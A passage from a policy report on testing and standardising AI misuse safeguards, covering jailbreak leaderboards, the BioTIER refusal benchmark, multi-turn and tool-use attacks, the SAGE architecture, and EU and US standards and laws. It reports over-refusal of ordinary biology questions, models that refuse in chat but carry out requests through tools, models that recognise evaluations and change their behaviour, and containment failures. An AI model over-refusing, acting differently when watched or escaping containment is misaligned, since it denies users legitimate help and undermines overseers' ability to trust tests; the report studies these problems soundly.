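Up to about 0.3% of variants could therefore work even though the test found none. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of draws, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. In a space of 100 million variants, 0.3% would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. There may be far fewer, or none, but the random test can't show which.

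More testing lowers the limit slowly. The testers would need about three million draws without a success to lower it to one in a million, which would still allow 100 working variants.

A skilled attacker also chooses variants deliberately. Against Gemini, the expert's variants succeeded about 26 times as often as the random ones. The same expert failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that failure is therefore useful additional evidence, but it reflects one person's choices.

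The tests also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses each response to improve the next attempt. FAR.AI excluded them because running them on so many goals would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where prepared attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the two models that did best on it. In FAR.AI's earlier experiment with layered defences, only an adapted attack succeeded.

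The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that easily available attacks rarely work on them. This is valuable protection against people with little skill or patience, and FAR.AI proposes resistance to such attacks as a minimum standard. The results don't show that either model would withstand a capable team with time to study it. The tests covered only chat, so they provide no evidence about agents that use tools.

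### Refusing the dangerous and permitting the benign

FAR.AI's leaderboard does not penalise models for refusing legitimate questions. Fable 5 blocked all 360 harmful goals when the testers asked directly, but in July 2026 it was also blocking most ordinary biology questions.

BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures both kinds of mistake. As SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains, 15 specialists with doctoral-level expertise wrote 542 prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds. They sorted the prompts into three sets:

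- 249 prompts ask for the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give anyone.
- 149 concern research that is useful but open to misuse. A model should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified researchers.
- 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects. A model should always answer them.

A model's "refuse" score is the share of prompts it refuses in the first two sets, and its "permit" score is the share it answers in the harmless set. SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers, including some models from 2022. Refuse scores ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. Permit scores varied much less. Many models answered every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%.

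The most cautious models tended to answer fewer harmless questions. But they mostly made their mistakes on questions close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, and did not refuse biology in general. SecureBio concludes that defining this boundary more clearly could reduce false refusals without giving up much safety. Anthropic took the same approach when it revised its biology filter to describe harmless uses in more detail.

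A model that gets a perfect permit score by answering all 144 harmless questions could still wrongly refuse about 2% of similar ones, by the same calculation as before. A university laboratory that sends hundreds of questions a week would notice refusals at that rate.

BioTIER does not yet test resistance to jailbreaks or questions in languages other than English. A high refuse score therefore shows only that a model recognises a dangerous question when someone asks it openly in English. FAR.AI's results show that this can offer little protection once someone disguises the question.

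### Beyond single prompts

In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can both mislead. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would do well on a test of refusals, but a person in crisis may need a sympathetic reply and directions to human help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company saying that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic wants tests to measure whether an answer makes harm more or less likely.

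Anthropic also wants to replace many single-prompt tests with simulated conversations. One AI model plays the user and reacts to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate. In one example, the simulated user gradually prepares a romance scam.

Experiments by Cisco, a technology company that sells security products, support this recommendation. Its researchers sent roughly 30,000 single prompts to 15 closed models and made nearly 7,000 attacks in longer conversations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with single prompts, depending on the model, and 8% to 88% of the time in longer conversations.

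There is no simple way to convert a model's score on single-prompt attacks into its score on attacks spread over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of the models tested over several turns, about 8%. A buyer who compared only single-prompt scores could choose a model that is more vulnerable in longer conversations.

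Even tests with several turns may stop too soon. Most use three to ten turns, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), which tested open models in much longer conversations. The models gave safe answers 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, but sustained pressure exposed failures that did not appear in the first-turn results.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to test how well five models' refusals in chat carry over to tool use. Models sometimes refused an unsafe request in text but carried it out when they could call a tool. In the worst case, a model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so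 the weaker signal can't be the whole explanation.

AI judges make it affordable to grade thousands of conversations, but Anthropic warns that they can miss harmful content or give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. A judge may also accept a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking judges' grades against those of human experts, as FAR.AI did.

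A model may also realise that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has seen models recognise evaluations and change their behaviour, and that the company suspects this happens more often than researchers can detect. Realistic scenarios may be harder to recognise as tests, but they can be dangerous when the model is an agent. After its own containment failures, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. This was prudent, but it leaves less evidence about how agents behave online.

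### Why results are hard to compare

Two laboratories can test what appears to be the same model and get very different results. The *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, convened by the security organisation NTI and Concordia AI, distinguishes two reasons. The laboratories may have tested different configurations of the system, with different instructions, tools, safeguards or settings. They may also have used different procedures, such as other tasks, more attempts or a stricter grader.

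A single setting can matter more than the choice of model. Cisco's longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. FAR.AI ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak, so people who use a faster setting may have weaker protection than the leaderboard suggests.

How a score should be read also depends on the type of access. A version for vetted biologists should answer BioTIER's 149 prompts about dual-use research, so a lower refuse score would be correct for that product. If a product redirects flagged requests to a weaker model, one tester might count the redirection as a refusal, while another might count the weaker model's reply as an answer.

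Testers define a successful attack differently. Anthropic's 2025 contest required one method to work on all ten questions, while FAR.AI required success on 75% of the goals in a domain. Other tests report the share of individual prompts or whole conversations that go wrong. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a bad answer at each turn, and the turns are independent, it will give at least one bad answer in about 33% of 20-turn conversations. Both percentages describe the same behaviour, but a reader who saw them in separate reports might think one model was much safer than the other.

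Test results also go out of date, sometimes without any announcement, so they need a date as well as a model name. In the three months it took to finish BioTIER, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had added a filter outside the model. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer of these prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

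Outsiders often can't repeat a test to settle a disagreement, because testers withhold the prompts and successful attacks. Publishing them would help people misuse the models and let developers train against the exact questions. FAR.AI, for example, gives its unredacted report only to governments, developers and established security researchers who ask for it.

Efforts are under way to make results easier to compare. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that has refocused on the science of evaluation, has published a best-practice document. A working group convened by NTI and Concordia AI brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, the UK and the US, and plans a common reporting template. The group will use only public information and won't certify individual models.

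A template would reveal many differences in settings and procedure, but the working group acknowledges that it could not establish that two tests measure the same thing. Comparisons within one study are more reliable because every model faces the same goals, grader and pass mark, though other conditions may still differ. For example, FAR.AI first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and the other models at higher ones. The lower level probably worked against these two models, which still came out best.

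## What a safeguard standard could specify

A standard could specify more than a reporting template. People who call for "standardised safeguards" may want companies to use the same words, publish the same facts, run the same tests, reach the same score, build to the same design or follow the same management routine. A company could do any one of these without doing the others.

Suppose a developer runs a filter for biology questions. Each kind of standard would affect the filter differently:

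| Kind of standard | What it fixes | What it leaves free | How an outsider checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | What counts as a "refusal" or a "dangerous" question | Everything about the filter itself | Reads the developer's documents |
| Reporting format | Which facts to publish, such as the miss rate and the false refusal rate | How the developer tests, and how good the results are | Compares the report with a checklist |
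| Test method | Prompts, settings, number of attempts and grading | The filter's design and its score | Repeats the test or inspects the records |
| Minimum result | The worst acceptable score | How the developer reaches it | Tests the product against the pass mark |
| Reference architecture | Which components exist and what each passes to the next | The choice of classifier, and often its threshold | Inspects the system and tests the connections |
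| Management process | Who reviews the filter, how often, and what records they keep | The design, the tests and usually the acceptable level of risk | Audits the records and interviews staff |

A minimum result requires a test method, and a test method requires agreed terms. A management process can exist without any of these, so an auditor could find a company's paperwork in order even though its filter misses most harmful requests.

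Anyone can publish a document and call it a standard. Formal standards bodies work through committees, which approve a work item, write drafts, invite public comment (a stage called an enquiry) and usually vote before publication. Most proposals written specifically for AI safeguards come from research groups, while most of the formal standards are about management.

### Shared terms

The word "guardrail" already has a formal definition that differs from the one used here. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines guardrails as "predefined constraints or rules" that limit a system's outputs and behaviour. A classifier that learned from examples doesn't clearly fit that definition, because nobody wrote its rules in advance. A filter on requests fits only indirectly, since it acts before there is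 any output to limit.

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy is the best example of a shared vocabulary for safeguards against biological misuse. It sorts measures by function, such as limiting capabilities, but does not identify which combination works best, because researchers are still learning how to measure resistance to new attacks. Companies can therefore agree on terms like these before they agree on which safeguards are effective.

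It is harder to agree on what counts as dangerous content. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide each of the three prompt sets in SecureBio's benchmark into themes, and each theme into categories. They also label every prompt with details such as the type of pathogen and the skill the question implies. Companies that disagree about dual-use questions could use these labels to state exactly where they differ.

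### Reporting formats

A company's report on a new model can describe a test so briefly that readers can't interpret the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives examples from reports on dangerous capabilities. Some companies claim that a model scored above the human average without specifying which humans. OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. This may have improved the test, but outsiders can't follow such changes unless the company documents them well.

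STREAM is a checklist for these reports, covering benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report has to answer just over 20 questions for a typical benchmark, in six groups:

- Threat relevance: which danger the test concerns, and what result would confirm the capability or rule it out
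- Construction and grading: how many questions there are, how the testers score them, and how well a human or automated grader agrees with others
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and what the testers did to get the model's best performance
- Model performance: average or best scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty
- Baseline: how people performed on the same test, or another point of comparison
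- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements

Outsiders can use the STREAM checklist to score a report, and companies can use a three-page template to write one. But STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a weak test could get a high score if its developer describes it fully.

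Full disclosure can also be dangerous if it reveals to a potential attacker which weapons questions a model answers well. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave such details out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* addresses the same problem with three proposed tiers of disclosure. An advantage of STREAM's method is that the public at least learns that somebody outside the company has seen the evidence.

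To judge a model's underlying ability from a capability test, readers need to know whether refusals or filters lowered its score. To judge its safeguards, they also need to know how hard the testers tried to get past them and how many legitimate requests the safeguards blocked. STREAM's questions on versions, grading and uncertainty would need few changes for safeguard tests, but it has no questions on false refusals or the attacker's budget.

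### GovAI's proposal for biological misuse

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, supplies much of what STREAM lacks for this purpose. The report makes seven recommendations under four principles. It received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

The principle of comparability covers two recommendations. Developers should report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for false flags on harmless prompts. They should also report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. Performance after a bypass matters because some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, as Anthropic found when it tested its classifiers. A bypass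 is less dangerous if it leaves the model barely able to do science.

Anthropic updated its biology filter in August 2026 without publishing a miss rate, a gap that a shared benchmark would have filled. Under GovAI's recommendations, the company would have reported results for dangerous and harmless prompts together, so readers could see whether the update had let more harmful requests through.

Another principle is to account for the deployment environment. GovAI recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment rather than for each model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different limits in biology, so a single figure would mislead readers about at least one of them.

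Many companies set safeguards by broad capability tier, so a model that has just entered a tier may get the same protection as one near the top. GovAI recommends specifying how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful to a would-be attacker within the tier. Marshall and colleagues describe a case where this could matter. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7 in abilities relevant to biological risk, but that it still fell below the company's next threshold. A separate recommendation is that developers report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings.

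The remaining principle is to preserve legitimate scientific use. As models become more capable, developers should give vetted researchers trusted access, and add other oversight to compensate wherever they relax the model's own restrictions. Anthropic uses such oversight in another field, requiring most participants in its cybersecurity programme to let it keep their data.

GovAI acknowledges that developers could follow all seven recommendations and still not know whether a deployment is safe enough. Most current evaluations test safeguards in or close to the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore outlines questions for assessing all the safeguards together and sketches how the answers could be combined into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker.

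The difficult part is combining the scores into one level. Suppose an assessor scores resistance to jailbreaks, identity checks and monitoring from 0 to 3. One deployment gets 3, 3 and 0, and another gets 2 for each. Both average 2, but the first has no monitoring, so it would never notice a skilled attacker who eventually got through. If the lowest score sets the level, the first deployment gets 0 and the second gets 2. Yet the first may be safer against someone who gives up after an afternoon, because it resists jailbreaks better. It therefore makes sense to judge levels separately for different attackers, as GovAI suggests. The assessor would also have to account for whether the layers fail together, which separate scores don't measure.

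### Test methods

BioTIER is the kind of shared benchmark that GovAI's first recommendation requires. SecureBio offers it to developers for testing before release and runs a public tracker of how leading models respond over time. The prompts vary in tone, length, directness and technical detail, so a model can't do well just by refusing anything that contains an alarming word. But a developer could train its model on the prompts, as with any fixed prompt set.

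The international bodies ISO and IEC are writing broader methods in a series called ISO/IEC 42119. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) lists a 34-page overview of AI testing, released in November 2025. Two further parts are closer to the testing of safeguards, and neither has reached publication:

- Part 7 gives guidance on red-teaming any kind of AI system, including how to identify risks and plan an assessment. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a page from the Serbian standards body, puts it at stage 20.00, the start of drafting, since April 2025. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German body's project page, also lists it as an approved work item.
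- Part 8 covers systems that take text prompts and generate text. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, it includes red-teaming, the interpretation of results and documentation, and a working group has prepared a draft. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarks and red-teaming.

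Part 8 is the best example of a formal test method for the chat models discussed here, but it covers only text inputs and outputs. Models sometimes use a tool to do what they refuse to do in chat, so a text-only test would miss some failures in agents. Part 7 has a wider scope, but two teams following the same red-teaming procedure can still differ in skill, which made a large difference in FAR.AI's tests.

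Outside testers also need suitable access to models. SecureBio helped write and has adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. To meet it, SecureBio tests models before release in a form as close as possible to the final product, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, which show what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. Evaluators can't make developers grant this access.

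### A minimum result

Marshall and colleagues point out that uneven safeguards let people collect from several models what no single one would provide. They call this "safeguard arbitrage", and suggest that developers could adopt BioTIER as a common minimum to prevent it. To serve as a minimum, the benchmark would need pass marks. A pass mark of 95% on the 249 most dangerous prompts, for instance, would let a model answer up to 12 of them. If all 12 concerned one theme, the model could pass with a serious gap, so a sensible minimum would set a pass mark for each theme as well as for the total.

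The most developed proposal for a minimum is the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which Timm and colleagues published with their leaderboard in July 2026. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a defined set of common jailbreak techniques and their combinations. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably produce usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks.

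The standard measures whether attacks succeed and leaves developers free to choose their defences. Timm and colleagues recommend several, including separate filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, and tests against combined attacks.

The researchers treat the standard as a minimum. They consider it very difficult to define how robust a model should be, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. They find it much easier to define the least a developer should do, which is to use publicly described defences that several competitors already run in their products. A failed test therefore shows that better engineering could have prevented the problem, though a model that passes may still be insecure.

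Version 1.0 has large gaps, most of which Timm and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out adaptive attacks, other kinds of jailbreak, other areas of harm, and failures that don't involve misuse, such as an agent exceeding its authority. They chose weapons and cyberattacks partly because developers have worked hardest on those, and they infer that a model with weak safeguards there probably has weak ones elsewhere. But strong safeguards in the tested areas don't imply strong ones elsewhere, since a developer could neglect the rest. The standard also sets no limit on false refusals.

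Its wording would need to be more precise before an auditor could use it, because "reasonable", "readily discoverable" and "reliably" are all open to interpretation. The leaderboard defines "reliably" as working on more than 75% of the harmful goals in a domain, but a method that works on 70% would still help an attacker a great deal.

FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. This should keep it useful, but a statement that a model "meets the standard" will need a version number and a date. Because the floor is tied to what competitors already do, meeting it shows that a developer has kept up with the industry, but not that the industry's safeguards are strong enough for the models they protect.

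### A reference architecture

SAGE, the control architecture that Eslamimehr proposed in July 2026, specifies which safeguard components a system should have and what they must exchange. It starts with a release manifest, a signed file that identifies one exact combination of model, instructions, tools and routing. The system may go live only if all of these conditions hold:

- Independent approvers for security and for safety have signed the manifest, and it has not expired.
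- No finding that should block release remains unresolved.
- Access controls, monitoring, security measures and a way to return to an earlier version are ready.
- The measured risk in each of six domains, including cyberattacks, fraud and violence, is no higher than the limit set for it.

If any condition fails, the system stays offline. A significant change to the model or its tools cancels the approval, so a developer couldn't rely on tests of an earlier version.

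Once the system is running, several detectors score each request, and the highest score is used. A separate policy program then picks one of five actions, ranging from a normal answer to starting an incident procedure that people have already authorised. It first rules out any action whose catastrophic risk exceeds a ceiling. It then compares the remaining actions on the harm of wrongly refusing a legitimate user, loss of privacy, delay and reviewers' workload. If every action exceeds the ceiling, it picks the least dangerous legal one.

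To estimate the risk of an action, SAGE can use this formula:

K = (1 − ε) × expected loss + ε × worst possible loss

Here ε represents how far the developer thinks its risk estimates could be wrong because real use differs from the test data. Suppose that answering a request has an expected loss of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst possible loss is 1, and the ceiling on K is 0.05. If ε is 0.05, K is about 0.06 and the system is not allowed to answer normally. If ε is 0.02, K falls to about 0.03 and a normal answer is allowed.

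Two companies could build the same architecture and treat the same question differently, because each sets its own ε and ceiling. The architecture records those choices in a signed file that an auditor could inspect, but it doesn't determine whether they are good. Using the highest detector score also means that false refusals will tend to accumulate as detectors are added, because each new detector can raise that score but never lower it. The same happens in any stack where one layer can block a request alone.

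SAGE also separates detecting a problem from acting against a person. A classifier can restrict an answer, but it can't authorise a report to anyone outside the company, which requires a valid authorisation and a person's recorded approval. The controls after release can reduce access, disable tools or restore an approved version, but they can't approve themselves or change their own thresholds.

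Only part of this exists as working software. Eslamimehr built a benchmark, the programs that collect and grade answers, two small formal models of the control rules, and tests that check, for example, whether an expired manifest stops a release. The services for signing, access control, storing evidence, human review and rollback exist only as specifications. The software has never controlled live traffic.

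The benchmark sent 84 test cases to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It tested the models without the SAGE architecture, so it provides no evidence that SAGE makes a model safer. Because of failures in the automated grading, only 375 of the 794 answers received a score.

SAGE's formal models are more relevant. A program checked every path through a simplified system of nine states and found none by which an unprivileged component could reach the state in which information leaves the company. In a second model, with eight states, every breach led to containment or rollback. These results show that the rules are consistent, but a real product could still have a fault in the software that connects the parts. Anthropic's 2025 prototype had such a fault, which let text through after the output filter had flagged it. SAGE's formal guarantees also don't cover theft of the weights,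 compromised training or the manipulation of authorised staff.

### Management processes

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the general standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It requires a company to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. Independent bodies can certify companies that meet these requirements. The standard applies to a bank using a credit model as much as to the developer of a leading language model, and it sets no miss rate or other performance level for safeguards.

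ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is more specific and is the best example of a process that follows a system through its life. It has 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Number of principles | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | Awareness of threats; design for security; risk assessment; human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5 | Protection of assets; infrastructure; supply chain; documentation of data, models and prompts; testing |
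| Secure deployment | 1 | Communication with users and other affected people |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | Updates and patches; monitoring of the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 1 | Disposal of data and models |

These principles break down into more detailed provisions. In the standard's April 2025 predecessor, ETSI (2025) counted 72 items that a company could track. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms, which makes the standard easier to check than a general statement of good practice.

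ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) gives 15 January 2026 as the publication date and notes that national standards organisations had approved it in a vote. Those organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

However, EN 304 223 is about protecting AI systems from attacks such as data poisoning and hidden instructions. None of its 13 principles specifically covers refusing dangerous requests. A company could probably comply with the standard and still let its model answer questions about weapons. A planned ETSI report will apply the principles to generative AI, but IDM lists the report's subjects as deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

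The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a risk management standard, prEN 18228. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes a process in which the provider of an AI system identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, controls those risks, and monitors whether the controls work. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify what level is acceptable, according to DIN. Two companies could therefore follow the same process and accept very different miss rates.

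CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to members as a draft for enquiry in May 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November as the public comment period for the German and English edition. The next step may be quicker than usual, because a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows an AI standard with a positive enquiry to skip the formal vote. The committee would then address the enquiry comments in the next version, so the first edition could be published with known faults.

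A related European standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, mainly for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. That legal category depends largely on what a system is used for, so the standard isn't specifically about the most capable models. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the final approval stage closed on 11 June 2026 and gives 4 August as the publication date.

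None of these standards was written mainly for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares international risk management standards with the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. The company frameworks name particular dangers, set capability thresholds and specify when to run tests. But they often leave out how the company defines risk, why it chose a threshold, and how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards cover those questions thoroughly, but they are abstract and slow to change. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two.

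A US project has begun work of this kind. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a framework for risks particular to frontier AI, such as advanced cyber or biological threats. ANSI coordinates US standards work, and INCITS, a committee it accredits, is running the project. The announcement did not include a draft.

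ISO and IEC also have a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) names Gealy, one of the researchers behind the comparison, as the work item's leader. He also edits Part 8 of the testing series and co-edits prEN 18228, which may help keep the three consistent.

### What the drafts cover

The last column uses the eight lifecycle stages from the start of the report. Each entry is an interpretation of the draft's scope, because most of the drafts don't divide the lifecycle this way.

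| Draft | What it standardises | Status | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum taxonomy | Terms | Published July 2025 | Most stages, for biological misuse |
| STREAM | Reporting of capability tests | Version 1, 2025 | Testing |
| GovAI's proposal | Reporting of safeguards; sketch of levels | Research proposal, 2026 | Testing, release, upkeep |
| BioTIER | Test of refusals and false refusals | Published July 2026 | Testing, release, upkeep |
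| ISO/IEC 42119, Parts 7 and 8 | Test methods | Approved work items; Part 8 has a working draft | Testing |
| FAR.AI Minimal Standard | Minimum result | Version 1.0, July 2026 | Release, upkeep |
| SAGE | Architecture | Proposed July 2026; partly built | Testing, release, upkeep |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security process | Adopted December 2025 | Most stages, for security; internal use unclear |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | Published December 2023 | All in principle, without specific safeguards |
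| prEN 18228 | Risk management process | Draft; German comment period to 11 November 2026 | All in principle, without a fixed level of risk |
| EN 18286 | Quality management process | Approval closed June 2026; publication listed for August | Mainly up to release, and upkeep |
| INCITS frontier AI project | Risk management process | Opened to participants June 2026 | Not yet settled |

Testing and release get the most attention. For data collection and training, the process standards set general duties, such as documenting data and securing suppliers, but no draft in the table sets a minimum for how well a developer must filter hazardous text. BioTIER comes closest to being useful here, because Marshall and colleagues also intend its most dangerous set to guide what developers leave out of training data.

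Internal use is the most serious gap. The benchmarks and FAR.AI's standard test how a model answers outside users, so they give little evidence of whether a sandbox will contain a model or whether staff will stop a run after an alert. ETSI's standard covers secure infrastructure and monitoring, but it isn't designed for academics who build systems only for research, not deployment. It is unclear how it would apply to a company's internal research model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training runs cover this stage in much more detail, but they are one company's rules.

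The drafts also don't cover models that others have modified. A score for the developer's own product doesn't apply to a copy that a customer has fine-tuned or that someone has downloaded and retrained. A standard could require developers to attack modified versions before releasing a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But it would have to specify how much retraining to try, and researchers can't yet measure tamper resistance reliably.

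When a system is withdrawn, ETSI requires proper disposal of its data and models, which goes further than the safeguard schemes of the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Security Institute. Disposal works for a model on the developer's servers, but it doesn't help a customer who has to rebuild permission limits and safety tests on a replacement. Nobody can dispose of public weights once other people have copied them.

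## Laws and audits that call for safeguards

Developers are free to ignore most of the standards described so far until a law, court, auditor or customer starts to rely on one.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Laws on advanced AI usually refer to standards in general terms rather than requiring companies to meet a specific one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their safety plans. It doesn't name a specific standard, so a developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no performance level for safeguards.

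A law can also reward companies that meet a standard. The EU's AI Act does this with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume the company has met the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

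Under an early version of another California bill, SB 813, a developer sued over an injury could similarly have claimed a presumption of reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped the presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

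Even this weaker wording could pressure companies to get audited. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that voluntary audits could become "a de facto expectation" because companies would want one to show in court. The law rules out liability "solely" for failing to follow a standard, but a jury might still wonder why a company had skipped an audit when its competitors had gone through one.

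Auditors and customers can have the same effect without a change in the law. An auditor who is given no criteria will probably take them from a published standard. A hospital could refuse to buy a model without a BioTIER score, or an insurer could charge more to cover a company without an ISO certificate.

### The European Union

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and cyberattack. The Act leaves the choice of safeguards to the provider.

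The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but until harmonised standards exist for these duties, providers can rely on the code to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign has to show this another way.

The code's safety and security chapter gives examples of safeguards, including filtered training data, filters on inputs and outputs, trained refusals and staged access, but doesn't require a particular design. The measures a company chooses must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks, though the chapter sets no maximum miss rate. Companies must keep risk at an acceptable level, which each company defines for itself and must justify to the European Commission's AI Office.

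Companies do most of the checking themselves, but the code also requires independent outside evaluators except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts, so it does not have to rely on the company's own measurements. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

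### Published plans in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), implement and comply with it.

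The developer can choose what to promise, but it must then legally keep the promise. This gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer that promises a miss rate below 1% breaks the law if its filter misses 2%, but it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to use "appropriate" filters.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach to California's law. Both rely mainly on disclosure, and neither requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

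### OpenAI's plan for two legal regimes

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is intended to meet both SB 53 and the EU code. It is the public plan that SB 53 requires in California, and in the EU it is the public summary of a fuller safety and security framework. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still sets the company's general approach, including practices that OpenAI says go beyond current legal requirements.

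OpenAI's framework covers four kinds of risk, all of which the EU code names: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover manipulation as such, so the section on manipulation is mainly there to meet European law. It is also the least developed section. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

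For the other three, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A Tier 3 model in cybersecurity, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. GPT-6 Astra seems to fit that description, judging by what OpenAI said about it in September.

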